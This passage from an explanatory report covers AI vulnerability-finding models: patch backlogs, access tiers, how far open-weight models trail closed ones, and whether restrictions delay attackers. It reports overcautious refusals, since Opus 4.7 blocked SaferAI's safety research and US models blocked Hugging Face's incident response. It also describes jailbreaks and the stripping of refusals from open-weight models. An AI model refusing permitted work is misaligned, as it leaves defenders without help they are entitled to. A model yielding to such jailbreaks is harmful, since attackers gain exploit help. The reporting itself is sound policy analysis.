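| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
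| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled. Some of those reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Even allowing for both, people are finding flaws with AI much faster than maintainers are repairing them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those.

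Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's Claude Security product. They used Opus 4.7, a public model, so their speed came from having staff who could change the code, not from privileged access.

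In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since those details would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the totals, which outsiders have had trouble reconciling.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in the ledger behind it. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same group as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but these figures come from Anthropic's own records. The difference in ratings is a reason to be cautious about any count of serious flaws based on a model's ratings.

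OpenAI has published less about repairs. In August it reported more than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel and several in a database and a mobile system. It named one Chrome flaw that Google had fixed and said it was working with others on the rest. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) also credits GPT-6 Cyber with 948 exploits that raise a user's privileges on Linux. These totals measure the model's ability to find and exploit flaws and don't show how many have been repaired.

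### Who is left out and who might slip in

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 members. When Google introduced an earlier cyber model in July, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. A small organisation therefore could not tell how to qualify.

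The companies have since widened access. Anthropic's lowest tier admits individual maintainers. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It also supplies its models to security companies that build them into their own products, so those companies' customers may benefit without joining Daybreak.

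Subsidies make it cheaper to find flaws, but volunteers already lack the time to fix the ones they know about. Anthropic's launch commitments included up to $100 million in model usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Paying for more of maintainers' time would probably reduce the backlog more than additional scanning would. A better model alone would not have saved the schools that lost control of their PaperCut servers, because the patch already existed.

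Another objection is that criminals will steal approved accounts or that approved users will misuse them. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key and leaves Daybreak off until a user or administrator enables it. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived access keys.

These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop a dishonest employee of an approved company. A customer who passes an identity check may still lack permission to attack a particular system. Organisations also vouch for many of their own security controls. Monitoring can expose misuse later, and people may behave better when a company knows their names. But the monitoring records could be sensitive, since they may describe flaws that a customer has not yet repaired.

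Anthropic says it also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These checks reduce the risk that access will be diverted, but they may shut out honest defenders because of where they work.

Early access can also give large companies a commercial advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. HaystackID describes a hypothetical scenario in which insurers charge more to organisations outside the programme.

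The best reply is that everyone who uses Windows, Linux or Firefox benefits when its makers repair it first, which is a strong argument for giving those makers priority. The argument is weaker for a hospital with its own custom software, because repairs to someone else's code don't fix that software.

### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to match the hacking skills of closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

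The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

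Cost was no obstacle. AISI estimated that a long network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 gave an early indication in August, with a reported ExploitBench score of 54.4%. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai and CAISI used different setups, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were close (24.4% and 21.4%, respectively), so a rough comparison seems fair.

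By that measure, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. The score includes partial successes, so GLM-5.3 may still complete fewer exploits than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and one company came close sooner than that.

### What open-weight models refuse

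CAISI gave 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

The safety group SaferAI got a starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. The two findings about GLM-5.2 are compatible if the model reacts mainly to a stated bad purpose. Opus 4.7's refusals also show how strict safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, since SaferAI was doing safety research.

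People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals and use it where no company monitors its use, so better refusals would not solve the problem. If Z.ai discovers a dangerous gap in a model's safeguards after release, it can't recall downloaded copies.

According to Axios, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks to patch on average.

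Companies that host open-weight models can screen requests, but they don't necessarily do so. Ament and colleagues ran their Firefox experiments through several providers, including Z.ai, and none blocked or refused the work. They had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. Hosts could add screening like Anthropic's, which would stop some unskilled attackers, but other attackers would rent computers and run the model themselves.

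### Whether the restrictions buy time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. For example, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair 271 flaws in Firefox months before GLM-5.3 came out, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't use those flaws against an updated browser.

The open-source totals suggest that many other defenders can't use the time as well. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, at the long end of AISI's range, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The restrictions gave maintainers that time, but a lack of people limited what they could do with it.

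Others argue that the restrictions mainly hinder defenders, because attackers can use other models or jailbreak restricted ones. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading US models had blocked the work.

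Hugging Face's case shows that defenders can be harmed, though one case can't show how often this happens. Anthropic and OpenAI now list incident response among the uses their lower tiers allow, so getting approved in advance might have prevented the problem. But a company that first applies during a break-in may not be able to wait even two days.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues more broadly for open models, saying a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. That is a good reason to delay dangerous models, but it also means a few months' delay may be too short for the hospital.

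Restricting a model achieves less once open-weight models match its abilities. Opus 4.7 never got past the sandbox on ExploitBench, so blocking it from writing exploits now does little to hinder an attacker who can download GLM-5.3, but it still inconveniences defenders who use Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's rules partly reflect this. Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic relies more on vetting users, and lets Defense Access members use Mythos 5.2 within the limits of their tier. OpenAI's approach makes individual defenders wait longer for the best help, but a stolen approved account does more damage under Anthropic's.

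Known attacks don't show how long the restrictions delay attackers. Most attacks recorded in 2026 exploited fairly easy flaws, which could mean that restrictions kept the best models from criminals or that criminals didn't need those models. It would help to know how many attackers give up after a closed model refuses them, how many succeed with an open-weight model, and how much longer that takes them. No developer appears to have published such figures, and a company can't observe users once they switch to a model on their own machines.
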